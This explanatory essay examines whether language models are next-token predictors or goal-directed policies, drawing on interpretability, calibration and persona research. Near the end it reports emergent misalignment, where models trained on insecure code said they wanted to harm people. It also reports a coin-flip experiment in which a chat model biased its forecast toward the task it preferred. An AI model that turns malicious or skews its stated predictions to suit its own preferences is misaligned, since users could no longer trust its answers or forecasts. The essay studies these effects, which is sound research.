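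Kenton and colleagues' first check could help show whether the model chooses words for their effect on the walkers. A tester could add to the prompt that the walkers will follow a guide and ignore the directions. If the model had been choosing words for their effect, the landslide would no longer give it a reason to prefer "right". A base model would probably still prefer "right", because a writer describing that fork would.

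## What does a network compute when it produces a token?

A base model trained on text about the landslide and a network trained to guide walkers may both output "right" at the fork. The word alone doesn't show whether a network worked out what a writer would say or where the path leads. To find out, researchers examine the numbers the network computes before it produces the word.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in its input. Each layer reads these lists and adds to their values, and the network computes its next-token probabilities from the final version. The activations come without labels, so researchers need experiments to find out what they stand for.

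### What would count as evidence

The claim that a language model "has the goal of predicting the next token" can describe its behaviour or its mechanism. If it describes behaviour, it means only that the model's probabilities match text about as well as they would if someone were trying to make them match, which is true of any well-trained base model. If it describes mechanism, it means that the network represents accurate prediction as something to achieve and selects its outputs by comparing their likely results with that representation.

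A network that chose tokens to make later ones easier to predict might write monotonous text. Pretraining doesn't train a network to do this, because the text comes from an archive that the network's output can't change. Small models do sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, but a network that had only learned to continue patterns in its context would do that too, so the repetition isn't good evidence of a goal.

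A network counts as planning only if it represents a later word or event in advance and that representation influences what it does in the meantime. The text it produces may not show whether this happened. A poet who thinks of a rhyme before starting a line may write the same couplet as one who reaches the end and then looks for a rhyme.

Researchers often start with a probe, a simple formula fitted to read some quantity off the activations. If the probe works, the information is there, but the rest of the network may not use it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that when researchers supply the right answers to fit a probe, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or the probe. Researchers get stronger evidence from an intervention, in which they change some activations while the network runs and check whether its output changes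 as their explanation predicts.

### Keeping track of a hidden source

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial text. They knew the exact process that generated the text, so they could calculate what an ideal predictor would believe at every point.

One of their illustrations is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is, and has to infer it from the digits. Let $\eta$ list the probabilities of the machine's hidden states, and let the matrix $T^{(x)}$ give the probability of printing $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. After the reader sees $x$, the probabilities become

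$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and Shai and colleagues call the result a belief state. For the repeating machine it gives:

| Digits seen | About to print the fixed 0 | About to print the fixed 1 | About to print the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
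|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The best forecast of the next digit is the same in every row, but the readers know different things about the digit after it. A network that carries forward only its internal state has to preserve that difference to predict the later digit well. A transformer can look back at the earlier digits and recompute the answer, so it is less obvious what a transformer will keep.

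The main experiment used a source with three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear formula to estimate the ideal probabilities from the transformer's 64 activations at each position, and the formula's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the formula to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so fitting the formula wasn't enough on its own to produce the fractal.

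They then used a source that prints two random digits followed by a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between the belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-token forecasts much less closely (0.31). The researchers could recover the full pattern only by combining all the layers. The last layer needs only enough information to predict the next token, and it had lost some of the distinctions between belief states.

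These networks were trained only to predict the next token, but they also represented the more distant future. The evidence comes from probes of networks trained on sources with three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. The network wasn't planning, because its predictions had no effect on the digits the source produced.

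### Counting to the end of a line

Text from old emails and scanned articles often has lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to compute how many characters are on the line, how many fit, and how long the next word is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Haiku is a commercial model that had been through post-training, but the skill probably comes from pretraining, because the training text contains many such lines and even tiny models can learn it.

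In one prompt, the lines are up to 50 characters wide, and the last line so far is 42 characters long and ends with "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so the correct next token is a line break. If the text is about tin instead, the next word fits on the line.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for features, which are patterns of activation that respond to something a person can recognise. They found ten that respond to different ranges of the character count. Together, the activations trace a curve that twists through six dimensions as the count rises. Other activations trace a similar curve for the width of the previous line. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions, rotate one curve against the other so that the two align when the line is nearly full. The network then combines the remaining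 space with the length of the word it predicts.

The researchers confirmed this account by intervening on the activations. When they replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with those for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. When they deleted the six-dimensional part of the activations, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break.

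Alexander uses this study in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* because finding the line break is literally next-token prediction, yet the computation consists of rotating curves. The network also has to identify "aluminum" as the next word in order to predict that the next token is a line break instead. A feature that promotes "aluminum" is one of the two strongest inputs to the feature that predicts the break.

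The method also falls short of an ideal forecast. If eight characters remain on the line, "tin" has a probability of 40%, and three words too long to fit have 20% each, the best forecast gives the line break 60%, the total for the three long words. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that the model adds up these probabilities. It seems to check whether the single most likely word fits, and "tin" does. Training for accurate probabilities has produced a useful shortcut that works best when one word is much more likely than the others.

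### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A rhyme may be a whole line away, while the expected word in the line-break study was at most one token away. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it needed one.

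They tested whether these features mattered by suppressing them and adding a feature for "green". This changed the ending only if they did it at the line break. It could also change the rest of the line. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" feature promotes the word "like", which leads to a comparison with an animal. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model normally wrote about a peaceful night, but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

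Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans. To trace the computation, they trained a second, more readable network to stand in for parts of the model. This method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish cases where it had worked.

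Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same mechanism in four open base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a rhyme word at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't affect the rhyme at the end. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The intervention worked only just before the model had to produce the rhyme, as expected if the models were improvising.

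Haiku had been through post-training and the base models had not, but Haiku is also far larger, so comparing them can't show that planning comes from post-training. Size may explain much of the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and found that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break as models get larger. Jacopin's way of finding features also favours those that produce a word immediately, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form, and Jacopin doesn't consider the result a refutation. Comparing the base and chat versions of the same model would be a fairer test of post-training.

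A model may not use information until well after it becomes available. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes larger models that start the second line of a poem with little planning. Around the middle of the line, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active, and these cause the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line.

*What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a test for planning that doesn't involve looking for particular features. The test takes a line the model has written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deletes the earlier line that set the rhyme, and has the model choose the last word again. If the model was planning to end the line with "trick", the preceding words should make "trick" more likely than the words of a line written for a different rhyme would.

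### Is a plan different from a forecast?

Even a clear case of planning doesn't show that a network is a policy rather than a predictor. Human poets often choose their rhymes in advance, and the rhyme affects the words that lead up to it. A network therefore predicts those words better if it works out the likely rhyme first.

Suppose half of the poems in an archive that reach a certain line break go on to end in "rabbit" and half in "habit". The word "like" appears in the middle of 80% of the "rabbit" lines and 10% of the "habit" lines. A forecaster keeps both endings open and gives "like" a probability of

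$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45.$$

A poet who has decided to end the line with "rabbit" would use "like" 80% of the time. A network that settled on "rabbit" at the line break would likewise give "like" a probability of 80%, and its average log loss on that word would be 0.99 nats, compared with 0.69 if it had allowed for the other possible endings. Prediction training therefore favours representing the possible endings but penalises choosing one too early.

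The network can't internally select "rabbit" in half of its runs, because the sampling software makes every random choice. If the software draws "like", the probability of "rabbit" rises from 50% to 89%. A forecaster can therefore produce a coherent line without fixing the ending at the start.

Lindsey and colleagues' model had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once, which is compatible with a forecast that keeps both endings open. To test whether it was a forecast, researchers would need to compare each feature's influence with how often each ending occurs. The experiment shows that representing an ending affects the words that lead up to it, which would be true whether the model was forecasting the ending or choosing it.

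### Looking ahead in games

Researchers have also found representations of future moves in networks trained to play games. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban network that had learned by reinforcement learning, without a separate world model. They used probes to find representations of the directions in which the network would later push the boxes. Changing these representations changed the network's route, so the network was using them as a plan. The evidence comes from one puzzle and one type of network, which runs several rounds of computation before each move.

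Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero looks ahead, even when it picks a move without the program's usual search. In positions with a clear best line of play, disturbing the activations for the square of a later move could make the network choose a worse current move. A probe of the activations could also identify the best move two turns later.

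Leela's network is a policy in the ordinary sense, because the program uses it to choose moves. But it is a less clear example of a network trained to act, because its developers train the move probabilities with log loss, the penalty used to pretrain language models. The target is the move frequencies from a long search, so the network learns to predict the result of a search for winning moves. Its look-ahead may be the most efficient way to make that prediction.

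### Getting a world model out of a policy

Richens and colleagues proved that under certain conditions agents have to learn how their environment works and cannot succeed with only a collection of useful reactions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, but Richens and colleagues define it strictly as a table that gives, for every situation and action, the approximate probability of each situation that could follow.

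They assume an environment with finitely many situations and at least two actions. Its rules never change, and the agent can see the whole situation and can get from any situation to any other. The agent receives a goal and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action. Goals can have many stages and offer alternatives. On every goal with up to $n$ stages, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

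The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the mouse on the ice, which reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75, can return to the middle and try again as often as it likes. It begins by pressing one of two levers. The left lever commits it to trying to go right ten times and succeeding at most $k$ times. The right lever commits it to succeeding more than $k$ times in ten tries. A perfect agent presses the lever for the more likely outcome.

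With $k = 7$, the chance of at most seven arrivals is 47%, so the mouse presses the right lever. With $k = 8$, the chance of at most eight is 76%, so it presses the left one. An experimenter who sees only the lever presses can infer from the switch at eight that the mouse's chance of reaching the chosen side is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 1,000 attempts per bet, the switch would come at 750, and the range would be only about 0.001 wide.

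For imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.75 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success on goals with 100 stages, the error in the estimate of $P$ is at most about 0.065. If the agent achieves only 10% of the best possible success, but on goals with 10,000 stages, the error is still at most 0.02. Success on long goals therefore requires an accurate model, even if the agent usually fails.

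The result doesn't apply to an agent whose goals all end after one action. If a mouse goes right because that gives it the better chance of cheese, an observer learns which direction is better but not how likely either is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't use such a policy to put a useful limit on any single probability.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

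Language models usually sample their outputs, so an agent built on one may respond differently to the same input. It also rarely sees the whole situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents. For agents that act at random in a fully visible environment, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to succeed on far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

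An outsider can therefore reconstruct a predictor of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently general policy. In that sense the policy contains a predictor, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent consults it. The proof uses only the policy's choices, so it would apply equally to a mouse that had memorised the right lever for every bet. Applying the theorem to a coding agent would first require showing that the agent succeeds often enough on a suitable range of long goals.

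Conversely, a planning procedure can work out a policy from a world model and a goal.

### Predicting the reply before acting

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning, so researchers can sometimes see them predict what a command will do before they run it. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to make such predictions. The model read a record of an agent's work and its latest action, then predicted the reply from the terminal, website or other software. Reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that were faithful to the real replies, and the model took no actions during this training.

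The team then had the model carry out tasks itself. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The team also checked the explicit predictions in the model's reasoning. Before the training, 69.9% of them matched what happened, and afterwards 78.3% did.

One task was to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would route a message first and check its address later, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the address check came first, added the address to the server's list of known recipients, and completed the task.

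The Qwen team concludes that the model acts better because it predicts better. The mail-server case fits that explanation, but the two improvements could also be separate effects of the same training. The accuracy figures cover only steps where the model wrote a prediction, and the trained model may have chosen steps that were easier to predict.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, published an audit in September 2026 that separates these explanations for other models and training methods. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the replies in ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks. One version learned from the correct replies. Another learned from real replies that belonged to different actions, so that what it learned about the game was wrong. For a third version, a coin flip decided the reward. The table shows the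 results when the game listed the available actions:

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in a single attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Correct replies | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched replies | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin-flip reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched replies made the model a much worse predictor than it had been before, but it completed three times as many tasks in a single attempt. Training on correct replies instead raised the completion rate by less than three further percentage points. When the game didn't list the available actions, the model trained on correct replies did worst of the three trained versions, completing 9.0% of tasks per attempt, compared with 14.5% for the model trained on mismatched replies.

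In one game, the model trained on mismatched replies was holding an apple that it had to heat. It reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave anyway. The microwave worked, and the model finished the task. All the trained versions compared more options before acting and spent less time repeating cycles of actions. The share of steps spent in such cycles fell from 24.7% without training to 1.9% after training with the coin flip.

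A random reward helps, which is odd because the average policy gradient is zero when the reward is independent of the response. The improvement must come from some other part of the training procedure, not from information about which responses were good.

The audit doesn't show why Qwen-AgentWorld's model improved, since that model was larger and had different training. It does show the need for a comparison with a model that had the same training on wrong replies. Accurate predictions can clearly help when another part of the system uses them, as the critic does in Gao and colleagues' agent. An agent that writes its prediction into its reasoning might not use it.

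### Could anything inside the network settle the question?

No feature found so far is unique to predictors or to policies. Networks trained only to predict represent information about the distant future, and a general policy has to contain a model of its environment. A Sokoban network, a chess network and a language model all contain representations of later moves or words.

A network that predicts the moves of chess players needs to represent which moves win, because players try to make them. So finding a representation of what is good or bad in a network wouldn't show whether it is a predictor or a policy.

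The difference would have to lie in how the network uses what it represents. Suppose researchers could find one set of activations for where each path leads and another for what the writer of the directions believes. At first, the right-hand path leads to the hut and the writer knows it. The researchers could then change one set at a time:

| Change inside the network | A predictor of the writer | A policy for getting walkers to the hut |
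|---|---|---|
| The left-hand path now leads to the hut, but the writer still believes the right-hand one does | Still writes "right" | Switches to "left" |
| The writer now believes the left-hand path leads to the hut, but the right-hand one still does | Switches to "left" | Still writes "right" |

None of the experiments described here made this comparison. It would require finding both sets of activations and changing one without disturbing the other, which is much harder than finding a feature for "rabbit". The result could also vary with the input. The same network's output could depend on the activations for the writer's beliefs when the prompt looks like an old trail guide, and on those for the path when a walker asks for help.

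## Is a chat model still predicting anything?

During pretraining, a network predicts the next token of a document that somebody has already written. A chat model writes new text, so there is no existing document for it to predict. People who still call it a predictor could mean that it can still forecast other people's text well, that it forecasts what it is about to write itself, or that it forecasts what its persona (the character it answers as, such as a helpful assistant) would say. Researchers have tested each claim, and the results differ.

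### Text by other people

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with chat models made from them using RLHF. Every model was scored on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, news stories published after the models came out, and conversations with assistants. The score was perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average log loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

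The chat models did worse than their base models on all nine collections. This is surprising for the conversations, which resemble the text that developers want these models to write, but not for web pages.

A model can be expected to predict the text it learned somewhat less well whenever a reward moves it away from that text. In the trail archive, "left", "right" and "back" occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A base model with exactly those probabilities has a perplexity of about 2.5 on the archive, compared with about 2.8 for the walking app's best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1.

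A chat model might still rank the possible next tokens correctly and only give them the wrong probabilities. Li and colleagues tested this with the Shannon game, which counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one, and Llama 2 Chat also did worse than Llama 2 on this measure. They then trained the base and chat models further on each collection, and the chat models still did worse. They conclude that the ability to predict isn't trivial to recover, but not that it has vanished from the weights. The chat models also started from a worse position, so the same amount of extra training wouldn't necessarily have closed the gap.

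These models date from 2023 and 2024. More recent studies have mostly measured how widely a model spreads its probability, not how well it forecasts other people's text. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), provides some informal evidence from a newer model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model produced the closing lines of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, as if the request were text inside the file. In their experience, chat models usually continue text like base models when the chat formatting is missing. This shows that the tendency to continue documents remains after post-training, but it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are.

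### Answers and their frequencies

We can check a model's probabilities by comparing them with facts. Earlier studies found base models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer. Open questions are harder to score because a model can word the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question, counted those with the same meaning as one answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. By this measure, a calibrated model's most common answer is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where that answer has a 70% share.

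More than 650 tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using mathematics problems, trivia and difficult factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered straight away, even though pretraining scores tokens and not the meaning of an answer.

The explanation starts with log loss, which pretraining minimises. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Moving 10 percentage points of probability away from its top answers would lower its loss by about 0.02 nats per question, and pretraining should find an improvement that simple. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence would lower its loss.

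To make the adjustment, though, the network must estimate, before it produces the first token, how often it will end up answering "Paris". The researchers tested this by training a small add-on for each of several Qwen base models to state the model's distribution of answers directly from the question. This was easy for the same models that were well calibrated. A base model that is well calibrated on trivia therefore seems to contain a forecast of its own answer.

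Step-by-step reasoning disrupts calibration because the network can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up well below 100% of their responses.

Post-training can also worsen calibration. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on people's choices between answers. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, and DPO doesn't use one.

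A reward for correct answers pushes in the same direction. As in the trail example, it favours always giving the likelier answer, even if that answer has only a 70% chance of being right. The model is then right more often, but the frequency of its answers no longer tells a user how much to trust them. (The model could still write "I'm 70% sure", and developers can train that number separately.)

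### Its own text

A model's forecast of its own text can't be wrong in the ordinary sense, because text sampled directly from any set of probabilities will match them. The model's log loss on that text is, on average, the entropy of its distribution. So if a chat model has a lower log loss on its own text than a base model has on its own, that is because the chat model's probabilities are more concentrated.

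RLHF models concentrate probability strongly when they predict their own text. Li and colleagues found that the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9 on such text. For base models, the average was well below 0.7, both on their own text and on text by people. The RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models on text by people, so post-training had not made them more confident on all text.

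The researchers also collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. They sampled the base models more narrowly, with top-p at 0.7 instead of 0.9, so that both sets of answers had a similar variety of short phrases. The RLHF models' answers still had more long passages in common. On average, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in 60 of the 100 answers, and a quarter of the answers shared a passage of about a sentence.

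To see where shared passages fell in the models' answers, Li and colleagues lined up the answers with a method that biologists use to compare related sequences. When a Llama 2 RLHF model explained the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all its answers contained the same long passages in the same order, with varying text between them. The base model's answers had no such structure. The researchers call the shared passages anchor spans and suggest that they serve as a blueprint for a long answer. The answers follow a common outline, but the model may not be using that outline to plan, since training could have made each passage likely separately.

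Newer models show the same concentration. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is $e$ raised to the average entropy, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2, leaving roughly one plausible token at each step.

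They also found that the branching factor usually falls as a model writes, in both base and chat models. Inserting unexpected text raises it again. A base model became more predictable when they started its answer with a few words typical of a chat model. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that were already in the base model.

A model might also be less uncertain about its own text because chat answers are easy to predict, whoever writes them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested this in *From Simulation to Enaction*. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text, but the two kinds of text differ in topic, author and formatting. So they had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's uncertainty on all the answers, presented in the same format. Every model was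 less uncertain about its own answers than about any other model's. The base version of Llama showed no such difference.

The gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with about 2 billion. This is much smaller than the gap between chat answers and web text, but it is better evidence that a model responds differently to its own writing.

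To find out when the difference appears, Asvin G. and Lindsey tested OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training:

| Training so far | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Less uncertain than about others' text | More uncertain than about others' text |
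| DPO | Less uncertain | Less uncertain |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Gap widens | Gap widens most |

The researchers were surprised that the effect appeared early, because supervised fine-tuning and DPO don't require training a model on samples it is currently producing. A model can apparently come to treat its own text differently without such training.

Part of the mechanism seems to be surprise. The surprise $S$ of a token is its log loss, which averages out to the entropy $H$ on a model's own samples. The researchers added a single token to a text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The result was approximately

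$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + c.$$

Uncertainty about what followed rose after a token that was more surprising than expected and fell after one that was less surprising. The slope $a$ was similar for the base model and the chat model. But with chat formatting the constant $c$ was strongly negative, so uncertainty fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers changed the activations that track surprise, the output's entropy changed in the same direction, which is evidence that the network uses those activations.

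Some of the narrowing is in the subject of the answer. When a prompt asked for a food and an explanation of why it was interesting, the chat model wrote about far fewer different foods than the base model. The researchers then supplied the opening "Haggis is" and let each model continue. Over the next few hundred tokens, the chat model was more uncertain if the prompt had left the choice of food open than if it had asked about haggis. The base model was less uncertain if the choice had been open, probably because the opening narrowed down a question that had many possible answers.

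The chat model could also report that somebody else had written the start of its answer. The researchers could suppress these reports by replacing the stored activations for the open prompt with those from the prompt about haggis. This worked even when they made the replacement after the answer was complete, just before the model judged who had written it. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with something it computed while processing the prompt. That could be a forecast or a choice of topic, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them.

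### Does acting require being predictable?

Li and colleagues argue that the narrowing probably happens because an agent with a long-term goal has to be able to rely on its own later actions, so it has to make them predictable. A predictor, by contrast, has to preserve all the uncertainty in other people's text. They therefore expect a trade-off between acting and predicting in any network of a fixed size.

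One reason is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of ruining an answer, a 300-token answer avoids this only about 5% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it does so 74% of the time. Putting less probability on doubtful tokens therefore makes long answers much more reliable.

Their other reason is that random events are hard to plan around. Suppose a walker can reach the hut by turning left at two successive forks or right at both. Tossing a coin at each fork succeeds half the time, and always turning left succeeds every time. But tossing a coin at the first fork and then turning the same way at the second also succeeds every time, although nobody, including the walker, could have predicted the route. A language model can likewise match a later choice to an earlier random one, because its earlier tokens are part of its input. Being unpredictable can even help an agent, as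 in rock paper scissors against an opponent who studies its habits.

Acting well over many steps requires later actions to fit earlier ones. Predictable actions often help with this, but an agent doesn't need to know from the start what it will do.

The measurements also don't show why chat models' output distributions narrow. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite research in which limiting how far one update can change the policy, a standard step in reinforcement learning, lowered entropy even when the rewards were random. With random rewards, the narrowing can't have come from learning which actions work. The two-billion-parameter chat models also answer questions, even though they are no less uncertain about their own text than about another model's.

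The trade-off also doesn't have to affect every kind of text. A single network could keep a base model's probabilities for web pages and use concentrated ones for answers, because the formatting distinguishes the two. The chat version of Llama 3.1 does spread its probability widely on web text, but a wide spread can still be inaccurate, and the perplexity results show that earlier chat models did lose accuracy. The loss seems to result from the way developers trained those models, possibly made worse by limited capacity, and may not be inherent to acting. Li and colleagues suggest building systems that call on a separate predictor when they need one.

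### One simulation or many possible authors

The third claim is that a chat model predicts what a character would say. It grew out of an account of base models in *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name Janus. On this view, a base model is like a simulator that can run any of the characters in its training text and has no identity of its own. The characters can have goals, but the network that produces their words needn't share them.

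Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the word in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*. A base model doesn't pick one author and work out what that author would write. It averages over everyone who could have written the text so far:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\text{author}} P(\text{author} \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{next} \mid \text{text, author}).$$

Greenblatt's example is a prompt that reads like the start of a news report about the politician John McCain being seen bartending at a seedy nightclub. An OpenAI model from 2022 seemed to assign a probability of about 90% to the text coming from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Even certainty about the newspaper would leave the writer and date unknown.

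Suppose the remaining 10% goes to an ordinary newspaper. If The Onion would continue with a certain joke 30% of the time and the ordinary newspaper 2% of the time, the model should give the joke a probability of 27.2%, which is neither publication's figure. If the software then happens to draw the joke, the probability of The Onion rises to 99%. That is why a finished text can read as if a single author had been there from the start. (Greenblatt also pointed out that a model can predict well and still generate badly.)

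Commenters who liked the simulator view replied that they had always pictured a range of possible worlds that narrows as the text goes on. Greenblatt agreed that they had read the original essay correctly, but thought people normally mean something else by "simulation". Another commenter defended the word because it separates the network from its characters. Someone who thinks only of a predictor may end up asking whether the model wants to minimise its loss.

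The formula fits both pictures, so this dispute is mostly about which word misleads people less. Post-training raises the harder question of whether the model is still predicting anything. As one commenter observed, *Simulators* came out before ChatGPT, and the numbers a fine-tuned model assigns to tokens may no longer be probabilities of anything in the world. They may be closer to scores for how good each token would be.

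### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues think that much of the simulator view still applies after post-training. In their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, chatbot users are talking mainly to that character. The researchers don't claim the idea is new, but they collect the evidence for it.

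Much of the evidence comes from training that has surprisingly broad effects. For example, after developers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to say they wanted to harm people. The code itself doesn't explain this, but it makes sense if training changes the model's estimate of what kind of character the Assistant is.

We can see how this would work by treating each training example as evidence. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is careful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A careful assistant writes insecure code in 1% of its answers, and a malicious one in 50%. The probability of malice rises to 34% after one insecure answer and 96% after two. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, so the answers would be no evidence of malice. In training, too, researchers have found that the wider misbehaviour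 doesn't appear when the prompts request insecure code.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. The model then responded in German when they told it to answer as Pangolin, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Studies of activations show that a chat model represents the Assistant's traits with many of the same features it uses for characters in ordinary text.

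Under a strict version of the theory, post-training only revises the probabilities of different characters, so a chat model is still purely a predictor. Marks and colleagues consider this version too strong, partly because of an experiment with a coin.

In the experiment, a user's message says that Claude will do one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads means calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user gives the result. A good forecaster of the user's words would give heads and tails about equal probability, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads 88% and tails 1%. If real coins are fair, those figures have an average log loss of 2.37 nats, much worse than the 0.69 for an even forecast. In 50 variants of the message, the model generally favoured the result that led to the task Claude preferred,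 while its base model stayed close to even.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) suggests that the Assistant has a special place among a model's personas. In the study, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B summarised 30 news articles in the voices of 22 characters, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged, as each character and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written each summary. As the Assistant, it claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries as its own but only 5% of the pirate's. As the pirate, it claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it claimed only 30% of the pirate's.

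For the more distinctive characters, the best predictor of these claims was how much less uncertain the model was about a summary in that character's voice than in the Assistant's. Asvin G. also tried each of the other characters in the Assistant's place, but none predicted the claims as well across the group. The model behaves as if it were comparing how likely the pirate and the Assistant were to be the author. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but it doesn't fit the view that the Assistant is on an equal footing with the other characters.

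### Is anything behind the persona?

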